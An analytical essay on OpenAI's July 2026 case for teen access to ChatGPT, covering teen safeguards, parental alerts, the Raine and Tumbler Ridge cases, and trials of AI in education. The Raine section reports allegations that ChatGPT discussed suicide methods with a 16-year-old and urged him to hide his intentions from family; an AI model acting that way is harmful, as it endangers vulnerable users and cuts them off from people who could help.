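# OpenAI's July 2026 case for giving teenagers access to AI with safeguards

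## What did OpenAI publish in July 2026, and what led to it?

On 16 July 2026, OpenAI published *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), its case for keeping ChatGPT open to teenagers. ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers questions and carries out tasks. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), also from OpenAI, reported that it had more than 900 million weekly users, some of whom are teenagers. OpenAI argued that teenagers need AI before they reach adulthood, with protections suited to their age. Two events led to those protections: the suicide of a 16-year-old user in 2025, and a school shooting in 2026 by an 18-year-old whose account OpenAI had banned without telling the police.

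### Teen accounts and linked accounts

OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT and requires a parent's consent for users aged 13 to 17, according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie. An account is a teen account if its holder gives an age of 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that the holder is under 18. The estimate, which OpenAI calls age prediction, is based on account details and patterns of use. Teen accounts automatically get stricter content rules. OpenAI has called these default settings ChatGPT for Teens since 18 August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the name a month after the July post.

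A linked account is a teen account that a teenager and a parent have chosen to connect. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either can send the invitation and the other has to accept it. The parent can then change certain settings, such as Quiet Hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and receives parental alerts about a small set of serious risks. The parent cannot read the conversations. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does it.

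So a 15-year-old whose parents have never heard of the feature still gets the content rules, but nobody at home will get an alert.

### The post of 16 July

OpenAI's central argument was that keeping teenagers from AI until adulthood would leave them "less prepared to use one of the defining technologies of their time". It compared this to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet or search engines until 18. To show the value of access, OpenAI said that in a single week, nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. It also cited Oriana McKenzie, who told an OpenAI Academy event that ChatGPT had helped her come first in her high school class while leaving time for sport. Neither the figure nor her story directly shows what happens to teenagers who wait. OpenAI cited no study of that, so its claim rests on the comparison with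 the internet.

OpenAI attached a condition to access, namely that protections designed for teenagers must come with it, and listed four commitments:

- to put teen safety first, even where that may conflict with other goals;
- to encourage support from people in the real world when a teenager needs it;
- to treat teens as teens;
- to be transparent by setting clear expectations.

OpenAI gave each a single line. The first is the most demanding, because safety could conflict with a company's goal of getting people to use its product. However, OpenAI gave no example of a time it had chosen safety over such a goal.

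Most of the new features are for learning. Parents with a linked account can now set new chats to start by default in Study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of finished answers. Teenagers could already switch it on themselves. OpenAI also added starter prompts for tasks such as making flashcards or turning notes into a study guide, and a pronunciation tool that covers more than 61 languages. It extended its interactive maths and science exercises, which it said 18 million people use each week, to more than 250 further topics. Teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT will see more frequent reminders to take a break, and OpenAI will notify parents with linked accounts if it bans their child for violence. The other safeguards OpenAI described, including its limits on romantic roleplay and content about self-harm, were already in place.

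OpenAI named the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, as a partner on education. For mental health and child development, it named the American Psychological Association and two advisory groups of its own, the Global Physicians Network and the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. It said that it shares lessons with everyone.ai and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media and technology, and that it had joined the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) this year. It also repeated a call for global standards on young people's use of AI, to be developed through a dedicated institute. Naming these partners does not show that they endorse OpenAI's case. OpenAI quoted only one of its partners, Vidhya Ramalingam, the founder of Moonshot, which works to prevent violence online. She commented on alerts to parents and did not address whether teenagers should have access.

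### What Lauren Jonas told Semafor

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, made the comparison with social media that has since become part of the company's case. It does not appear in the post. She told the news site Semafor, "The principle here is to avoid the mistakes that were made before us," and "AI is not social media" (*AI companies move to protect teens*, 17 July 2026). Semafor paraphrased her reason for the second remark, which was that teenagers use the company's tools primarily for schoolwork. She did not name a company or specify a mistake in either quotation.

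Semafor then summarised the post in broader terms, saying that OpenAI believes children will be less prepared for adult life if they do not practise with the technology when young. OpenAI had written only that they would be less prepared to use AI. It is quite plausible that people who start using a tool later are worse at it for a while. The broader claim also requires that early skill with AI lasts and that it matters in work, study or ordinary life. Semafor also introduced the word "practice", which suggests a skill that improves with repetition, an idea OpenAI did not spell out.

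In the same item, Semafor reported that Anthropic, a rival AI company, requires users to enter a birth date that makes them adults, which is the policy OpenAI was arguing against. Semafor also noted that teenagers have little incentive to give their real age or connect a parent's account, which weakens OpenAI's approach.

Jonas's biography on the FOSI site, *Lauren Jonas*, gives her full title as Head of Youth Well-Being and Families and describes nearly a decade of work on young people's well-being. Before OpenAI she led youth well-being efforts at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and before that she was an entrepreneur. At OpenAI she is responsible for teen safety, family products and partnerships, including those with Common Sense Media and the toymaker Mattel. She knows first-hand from her time at Meta how a large platform handled these problems, so the "mistakes that were made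 before us" may include some from her own former field, although nothing in the two published remarks indicates whether she had Meta in mind.

### The death of Adam Raine

In July, OpenAI did not mention either of the two events by name. In the earlier one, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California high school student, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

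According to the *First Amended Complaint*, the later version of the suit by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with school subjects such as geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By November he was using it to explore his hobbies and possible careers, and late that autumn he began to tell it about his anxiety and his sense that life had no meaning. The parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, discussed methods of suicide with him, and urged him to hide his intentions from the people who might have stopped him. If the chronology is right, Adam was using the same account as a study aid and a confidant within a few months, which makes it hard to sort teenagers into those who use ChatGPT for school and those who use it for company.

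The parents blame the product's design, and much of their case concerns changes to OpenAI's rules. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and never end the conversation. In February 2025, the firm says, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care. The firm says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits its theory, but if Adam's condition was worsening, he might have used the chatbot more under either rule. The parents bring seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and seek damages and court-ordered safeguards.

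OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a court filing of 25 November 2025, it argued that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reproduces a passage in which the company also attributes the harm, at least in part, to his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI said on its website, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the parents had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context.

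A chatbot can point someone to help many times and still do what the parents describe in other messages, so the count of 100 referrals shows little without the transcripts, which have not been tested at trial. A California court has grouped the case with similar ones as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

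After the parents sued, OpenAI said it would change its safeguards and add extra protections for under-18s, CBS News reported. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the filing.

### Tumbler Ridge

Press accounts of the second event often confuse the dates. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and the attack took place about eight months later, on 10 February 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* puts the shooting in 2025, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, dates it to 12 February, the day the police published the victims' names.

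Police in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, received a report of a shooter at the secondary school at about 1:20 p.m. on 10 February, according to *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a release by the B.C. RCMP, the federal police force in the province. Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself. Five of the victims were pupils aged 12 or 13, and one worked at the school. She had shot the other two, her mother and her 11-year-old brother, at home before going to the school.

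OpenAI explained the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account and that human reviewers had then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. O'Leary said OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and would have referred the account under the newer criteria. O'Leary also wrote that the company learned of the shooter's second account only after the police named her, despite having a system meant to catch banned users who return.

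The plaintiffs give a harsher account of how OpenAI reached the decision, alleging that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. Thirty plaintiffs sued at the start of September, after seven earlier suits by victims' families (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The province filed its own suit on 21 September. Its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), so the public does not know what Van Rootselaar wrote or how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. The province contends that a call to the police would have prevented the attack,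 but no court has yet ruled on this.

### The alert to parents after a ban

OpenAI had announced the new parental alert on 13 July, three days before the post, in an update to its original parental-controls announcement, which its Swedish site carries under the title *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). Parents receive the alert only if OpenAI has banned a linked teen account for conversations relating to acts of violence, so a worrying conversation that does not lead to a ban produces no alert of this kind. The company said it does not intend the alert to cover fictional writing, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. These exclusions protect teenagers who write horror stories or play shooting games, but someone still has to decide whether a violent story is only a story. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that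 the line between harmless and harmful uses can be subtle.

Software first scans conversations for signs of violence. In July OpenAI said that a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to act against the account. Its later help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says such a review will take place before alerts about self-harm are sent, but for bans it says only that the process "may differ". If OpenAI deactivates the account, it tells the parent by email, text or push notification and briefly describes the concern. OpenAI decides separately whether to tell the police, which it reserves for an imminent and credible risk to others.

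OpenAI listed Moonshot among several experts it consulted on the design. Ramalingam called an alert "with a route to more context" a critical first step for families, and one of many measures that young people will need. But parents learn only the category of the offence, not what the child wrote, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot provide the transcript either. Most families will therefore have to get the context from the teenager.

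Engadget connected the alert with Tumbler Ridge, but the alert would not have reached Van Rootselaar's family when OpenAI banned her, because linked accounts did not exist until September 2025. She may also have been too old, since she was 17 or 18 at the time and alerts stop once OpenAI identifies an account holder as 18. Even under today's rules, her second account would not have been linked to a parent's until she or the parent sent an invitation and the other accepted it.

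## Will teens who cannot use AI be less prepared for adult life?

OpenAI made its claim about preparation in a single sentence, the one that compares waiting for AI with waiting for the internet. Written out in full, the argument needs something like these five premises:

1. AI will matter in the adult lives of today's teenagers.
2. Using AI well takes practice.
3. Practice before 18 gives people something that later practice does not.
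4. Ordinary use of ChatGPT is practice of that kind.
5. Safeguards keep the cost of access acceptable.

OpenAI defended the claim about safeguards at length by describing what it has built. It asserted that AI will matter, which is hard to dispute. To show that ordinary use is good practice, it cited its figure for how many teens use ChatGPT for learning and similar purposes, and said that early evaluation of tools like Study mode has shown "promising gains". It assumed without argument that using AI well takes practice and that the practice has to start before 18. The assumption about starting early matters a great deal, because if an 18-year-old can learn in a few months what a classmate learned over four years, teens who wait will be only slightly less prepared, however important AI becomes.

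### The comparison with the internet

Most people would probably agree that keeping teenagers off the internet until 18 would have been a mistake, but the reasons that come to mind have little to do with preparing for adult life. A 15-year-old without a search engine in 2005 would have had more trouble with homework, hobbies, and questions too embarrassing to ask a parent. Those losses at 15 would be a good argument for access even if the teenager had caught up by 19.

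Something close to OpenAI's thought experiment has already happened. People now in their fifties finished school before search engines were in common use, and many of them learned to use one as adults. It was not a fair test, because their classmates started just as late. But it does mean that people can learn a general-purpose tool like this later in life, and OpenAI's argument depends on that being difficult.

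Research on students and computers also gives OpenAI's claim little support. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviews earlier studies of laptops, home computers and internet access, and concludes that wider access to general-purpose technology tended to have limited, mixed or negative effects on academic performance. Software that adjusted to each student's level and gave immediate feedback had larger and more consistent benefits. These studies measured school results, not later skill with the internet, so they do not refute OpenAI's claim, but they do count against the idea that access alone is enough.

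ChatGPT can also do more of a student's work than a search engine could. A student who searched for a page on photosynthesis still had to read it and write a paragraph about it, while ChatGPT can write the paragraph for them.

### Could an 18-year-old catch up?

Using a chatbot well seems to take some skill. Khan Academy, a non-profit that provides free online lessons, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that Khan Academy's leaders later acknowledged that students often struggled to think of questions to ask it. In 2026 Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start by itself while students practise, which made this skill less necessary. AI companies also have an incentive to make their products easier to use, so a teenager who spent 2023 learning how to phrase prompts may find that newer products no longer require that skill.

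OpenAI itself has described how fast AI tools change. Its newsletter for the new school year, *A consequential moment for AI and education*, says that in just a few years learners went from text chatbots to systems that talk and turn ideas into working products. *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025), OpenAI's plan for teaching teenagers about AI, calls for lifelong learning because AI will continue to advance. If people have to keep relearning AI throughout their careers, what they learned at 14 will be a small part of their training.

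The best reply is that some habits outlast any one product, such as checking an answer against another source or breaking a large job into parts. In August 2026 OpenAI gave examples of teenagers who had probably learned such habits. Three students in Virginia used AI to speed up their research and prototyping for WiFind, which uses Wi-Fi signals to help locate survivors under rubble. Crystal Yang in Texas used ChatGPT to help develop Audemy, a collection of audio games for blind students that now has 200,000 users. These teenagers seem likely to cope with future tools, but OpenAI picked them because they are impressive, and a student who gets ChatGPT to finish a worksheet is not practising the same habits.

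The evidence on adults fits OpenAI's case less well. Contractor and Reyes list studies in which AI made people more productive in professional writing, software development, customer support and legal work. The tools are so new that nearly all of those workers must have first used them as adults, so the benefit clearly did not require practice as a teenager. The studies compared AI users with people who did not have AI, so they cannot rule out a further advantage for someone who started at 14.

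Competition is a better reason for parents to worry about a late start. A child kept off AI may have to compete for a university place or first job against applicants with years of practice. Even if the child catches up by 19, the gap could matter in an application made at 18. But OpenAI was arguing about teenagers in general, and if they all wait, none falls behind a classmate. They could still fall behind teenagers in countries that allow an earlier start.

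### Access and AI literacy

OpenAI sometimes writes as if teenagers are owed access to AI, regardless of whether it prepares them for adult life. The title of the July post uses the word "deserve", and in the November 2025 plan OpenAI wrote that teens "should have broad access to AI" in school, outside it, and while getting ready for a job. If access were a right, the burden would be on critics to show harm, not on OpenAI to show that an early start helps. But a right needs a basis, and in both documents OpenAI justifies access by benefits such as better learning and readiness for work, so its claim depends on whether teenagers get those benefits.

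In the November plan, OpenAI also distinguished access to AI from AI literacy, which it described as something adults teach so that students can interpret AI's answers critically, use it effectively and reduce its risks. The company wrote that safeguards alone are "not enough". It wanted teachers to decide how quickly AI enters the classroom, and it wanted schools to strengthen history, maths, science and literature, because students need knowledge before they can question an AI model's answers. In one suggested lesson, a history class compares primary sources with an AI-generated summary. OpenAI also proposed an Advanced Placement course in AI, a college-level course for American high school students.

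OpenAI repeated the distinction in August 2026 in *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation*. CodeAI is an organisation that runs AI courses for schools. OpenAI described "a gap between use and understanding", in which the vast majority of students already use AI but only 16% of high school leaders say that all of their students are learning the technical knowledge to understand it. The 16% figure sets a demanding standard, since a school that teaches most of its students would not meet it. But if OpenAI is right about the gap, several years of widespread use have not closed it, which is evidence against the premise that ordinary use is good practice.

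Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said its AI pilot had shown that students need guidance on how to use the tools, according to Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024). OpenAI's newsletter describes a study from Bocconi University in Italy in which AI improved the quality of students' work and training in critical thinking made the work more original. OpenAI concluded that students need both access and instruction.

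In July, however, OpenAI compared only two options, access with safeguards and no AI until adulthood. Schools could also teach AI literacy to students who don't have their own accounts. A teacher can put an AI summary on the classroom screen, or let students share a device under supervision. OpenAI could fairly answer that watching a demonstration is a poor way to practice, and its November plan calls for learning by doing. But supervised use at school would provide much of the preparation teens need without giving every 13-year-old a chatbot at home.

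### What happened when schools gave students AI

In the trials below, researchers tested students on the course subject, such as maths or science, mostly without AI during the test. None of the trials measured how well students could use AI afterwards. The results are still useful because they show what students do with AI when they have it and whether it weakens their other skills. Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

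A trial in Turkey shaped much of the debate. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high school maths students a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT and others a version restricted to hints that teachers had designed, while a control group had no AI. The figures here come from Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, which puts the sample at nearly 1,000 students. During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the restricted version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the restricted group scored about the same as the control group. Oreopoulos and Low also read the trial as evidence that unrestricted access did harm and that a tutoring version avoided it.

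Bastani and colleagues' 2025 study used GPT-4, which is now an old model. But the harm does not depend on the model being weak, since a better model finishes more of the homework. The result also matters for how OpenAI presents Study mode, because a teenager with a ChatGPT account can often use the ordinary chatbot instead.

#### Sierra Leone and English science classes

Google's trial in Sierra Leone had a more encouraging result, among students of about the relevant age. Ghahramani (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. According to Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the maths classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot,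 in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms were taught as usual. An outside organisation then tested all the students. The Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be large or close to nothing.

Teachers in this trial planned each lesson, wrote starter prompts, put students in pairs at a shared device, and led a class discussion afterwards. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages. Google and Fab AI wrote that the intervention was "not a technological fix". A teenager using ChatGPT alone has none of this support.

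Students who were already good at maths also gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of initial ability, which implies that a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 SD. This weakens one of OpenAI's better arguments for access, which it made in its August announcement by quoting Racquel Gibson, a maths teacher in Miami, who said AI can help students who have nobody at home to ask. She may be right that those students need help, but students who were behind gained the least in this trial.

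A trial of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, produced a slightly larger gain. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils who used Medly to revise for GCSE science, which pupils in England usually take at 16, did 0.33 SD better than those who revised in their usual way. However, only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the last one. A third of the control group dropped out, compared with 28% of the Medly group, and the comparison could be wrong if the pupils who left one group differed from those who left the other.

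#### Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools, covering 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily sessions for students who were behind in maths. Students in the other grades had their usual extra help, often with other practice software. Khanmigo provides hints and questions but not the answer, so it is closer to Study mode than to ordinary ChatGPT.

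The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy practice achieves about as much without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have added little. Although 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median student did so on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

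Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tool is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, focused instead on 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That figure is reasonable for students who stay in the programme, but it includes the effect of the ordinary practice exercises, so it is not an estimate of what the AI tutor adds.

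Two other studies of middle schools are consistent with this. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment in the same district, in which more than 6,000 students got either AI help or the software's standard help. Those with AI got through fewer questions but answered more of them correctly. In Arizona, students who solved at least two problems a week with an AI maths tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. But Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so the frequent users may have been more motivated.

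Tennessee is the most informative of these places for OpenAI's argument. Students there had free access, time set aside to use it and a teacher in the room, yet most still did not practise having a useful conversation with an AI system. Teenagers with a chatbot at home may be more interested in it, since they choose what to ask, but they may also be using it for something other than learning.

### The university trials

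Larger trials have studied university students, who are older than the people OpenAI was writing about, and their results differ widely. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. The researchers randomly assigned 30 instructors either to add an AI tutor to their course websites or to teach without one. When they compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower with the tutor, and recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the tutor, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

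Few students used the AI tutor, so it is hard to believe that grades fell because students let it do their thinking. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by nearly 2 SD on average to produce a drop of 0.29 SD across everyone. That is a very large effect for a chatbot that many of them opened once. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks the study does not support its main claims. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could also have affected the result.

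The study also did little to test tutoring. The tool gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply to the tool as the instructors set it up.

A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported almost the opposite. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and maths. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses with technical help from the researchers, and classes were randomly assigned to get the tools immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual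 students and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to who designed the tools. That is plausible, but their trial was too small to show which designs worked, and the courses also differed from Maryland's in other ways. Either way, the gains came from tools an instructor had tailored to a particular course. There is no such instructor for ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI says it designed for learning outside the classroom.

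The best evidence here for OpenAI's view is Contractor and Reyes's own experiment with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions allowed AI. Students with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and about three quarters of the gain remained a week later.

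Results varied with how students used ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of the AI users as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work for them. Students who asked for explanations kept their gains in test scores. Those who had ChatGPT write for them produced better essays at first, but the improvement disappeared once they had to write alone. Students were not randomly assigned to either approach, so differences between the students themselves may explain part of the gap.

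Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The overall record is mildly positive, so the results from Turkey and Maryland don't show that AI usually makes students worse. But the average includes many tools that researchers had restricted or customised for learning, so it doesn't estimate the effect of teenagers using a general-purpose chatbot as they please.

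### What is behind the "promising gains" from Study mode?

OpenAI used the phrase in July and again in August, both times without figures. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), published in March, gives the details. The company ran a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. The other students used one of two versions of Study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes.

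In microeconomics, the students with access to Study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, their scores were slightly better, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from chance. It said technical and onboarding problems had reduced the time some of them spent studying. The "promising gains" were therefore a clear gain in one of two subjects, among college students, after a short period of study.

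A more basic problem with using this trial in a debate about teenagers is that OpenAI compared Study mode with no AI and had no group using ordinary ChatGPT. The trial therefore cannot show that hints are better than finished answers, which is the idea behind Study mode. Bastani and colleagues compared hints with finished answers in Turkey, and their results support OpenAI's design choice better than OpenAI's own do.

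In March, OpenAI was fairly open about the trial's limits, writing that the analysis was still under way and that what really matters is whether the gains last. It is now working with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University to develop measures that track persistence, motivation, memory and other abilities over time. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* was suspicious of a company that responds to mixed results by inventing a new measure. The suspicion is understandable, but exam scores after 40 minutes of study are a poor guide to how several years of AI use affect a person, and the planned measures include established tests from outside OpenAI. A more useful safeguard would be for researchers to commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they are.

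### Could heavy use leave teenagers worse prepared?

Critics can argue that teenagers who use AI heavily will miss out on other skills, such as writing a clear argument or working through a problem without help. OpenAI was much more cautious about this risk in its education newsletter than in the July post. It called the research on AI and learning "early and mixed" and said it was paying attention to the danger of cognitive offloading, which means handing over to a machine the thinking a person would otherwise do.

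Worryingly, AI can improve students' homework without improving their learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which researchers randomly gave 75 students early access to an AI support system while 78 waited. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework but did no better on a midterm exam without AI, where the estimated effect was slightly negative. Igor Chirikov found a similar pattern in grades from 319 university courses between 2018 and 2025. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, and homework drove the increase rather than exams, according to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades*. Students who get good marks this way have no particular reason to suspect a problem.

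Studies of adults at work have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which customer support agents learned from working with AI. In another, doctors who perform endoscopies showed signs of losing skill after using AI routinely. In a third, engineers who had an AI assistant while learning a new software library did much worse when later tested without it.

Defenders of access can reply that these tests are artificial because adults will usually have AI with them, just as accountants have calculators for long division. This reply is good when the tool is reliable and the task is self-contained. It is weaker when the task is to judge whether an argument is sound or whether an AI-written report has left something out, because people need much of the underlying skill to notice such problems. OpenAI accepted this in its November plan, where it called for rigorous teaching of core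 subjects so that students can question what AI produces.

Most of the trials also involved fairly light use. The Gemini classrooms in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours in total, and Contractor and Reyes's students had one session. A teenager who relies on ChatGPT for most written homework from 13 to 18 would use AI far more than that, so neither the average gain of 0.19 SD nor the loss in Turkey is a safe guide to how it would affect them.

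### What would count as direct evidence?

OpenAI has cited no study showing that people who used AI as teenagers are better at using it as adults or get better jobs. None of the trials above compared early starters with late starters or followed students into work. There has barely been time for such a study, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and someone who started using it at 15 that month is now 19. OpenAI is supporting research at Bocconi and several other institutions into how AI affects students' academic paths and career decisions, but that is not yet evidence for its July claim.

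A suitable study could start with 16- and 17-year-olds and randomly assign their schools to three groups. The first group would give students teen accounts with the normal safeguards, the second would add lessons in AI literacy, and the third would provide the lessons but no accounts until 18. At 18, all students would get the same access and the same short course. Researchers would then set them realistic tasks using an AI tool that none of them had used before, such as finding planted mistakes in an AI-written report. They would repeat the tests after six months and after two years. They would also test writing and maths without AI, and track university results and jobs.

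The early starters would very likely do better on the first day. But if they were no longer ahead six months later, the case for preparation would be weak, and OpenAI would have to rest its argument on what teenagers gain from AI while they are still teenagers. A lead that lasted two years would strongly support OpenAI. Comparing schools that provided only accounts with schools that provided only lessons would also show whether access or teaching mattered more.

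The main difficulty is that many teenagers in the group without accounts would use a chatbot anyway. That would shrink the measured difference, so researchers would need to record how much AI each student actually used. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 SD also takes about 1,600 people in each group by the usual statistical standards, and considerably more if the lottery assigns whole schools. A sample that large is feasible, since the measures that OpenAI is developing with Tartu and Stanford are already being tried with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18, though only for several months. To test the July claim, the researchers would have to follow students like these into their twenties and find a comparable group who started using AI at 18.

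## Do teens use chatbots mainly for schoolwork?

Jonas's contrast between AI and social media rests on her claim, as Semafor paraphrased it, that teenagers use OpenAI's tools primarily for schoolwork. The July post's closest evidence is that nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT in a given week for at least one of four purposes: learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure is plausible, but it doesn't show what teens mainly use ChatGPT for. Independent surveys put schoolwork at or near the top of American teenagers' uses for chatbots, with entertainment close behind, and show that a minority use them for emotional support.

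### What the nine-in-ten figure counts

OpenAI's nine-in-ten figure is the share of teens who used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least once in a week, not the share of their chats that were about schoolwork. A girl who had 40 chats in a week, one about a chemistry worksheet and 39 about a break-up and arguments with her mother, would count, although homework made up only 2.5% of her chats. So would a classmate with 39 chats about homework and one about a crush. The figure would be the same whether nine in ten teens behaved like the girl or like her classmate. It is therefore consistent with both heavy and light companion use, meaning the use of a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support. Adam Raine would have counted in any week when he asked ChatGPT about chemistry, even if most of his chats that week were about other things.

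The categories are also much broader than schoolwork. "Information" could cover a football score, the side effects of a medicine or the signs that a friend is angry with you. OpenAI did not define any of the four categories, so outsiders cannot tell which one would include a question about how to apologise to a boyfriend.

OpenAI also did not say how many teens it had studied, in which countries, or in which week. The week matters because a figure from March could be quite different from one from July. According to OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), Americans of all ages send more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer.

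OpenAI has been more open about its data on adults. When it reported that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, it said the figure came from a 0.1% sample of users and gave the dates when they had opened their accounts. Its large 2025 study of what people do with ChatGPT left out everyone under 18, according to Gizmodo, and the age groups in its Signals usage data start at 18 to 24.

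Some teenagers are probably missing from the nine-in-ten figure. A 15-year-old who gave an adult's birth date counts as a teen only if age prediction flags her as a minor. In tests described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version. People can also use ChatGPT without signing up. Teens who want the romantic roleplay that teen accounts restrict have a reason to claim to be adults, so the missing teens may well include more companion users than the teens OpenAI counted. This is a guess, and OpenAI has published no data that would test it.

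OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the share of teens' messages that concern schoolwork, personal problems, entertainment and so on. It must already have some way of sorting teens' activity by purpose to have produced the figure it published, which would weaken any objection that analysing children's conversations is intrusive.

### What the surveys found

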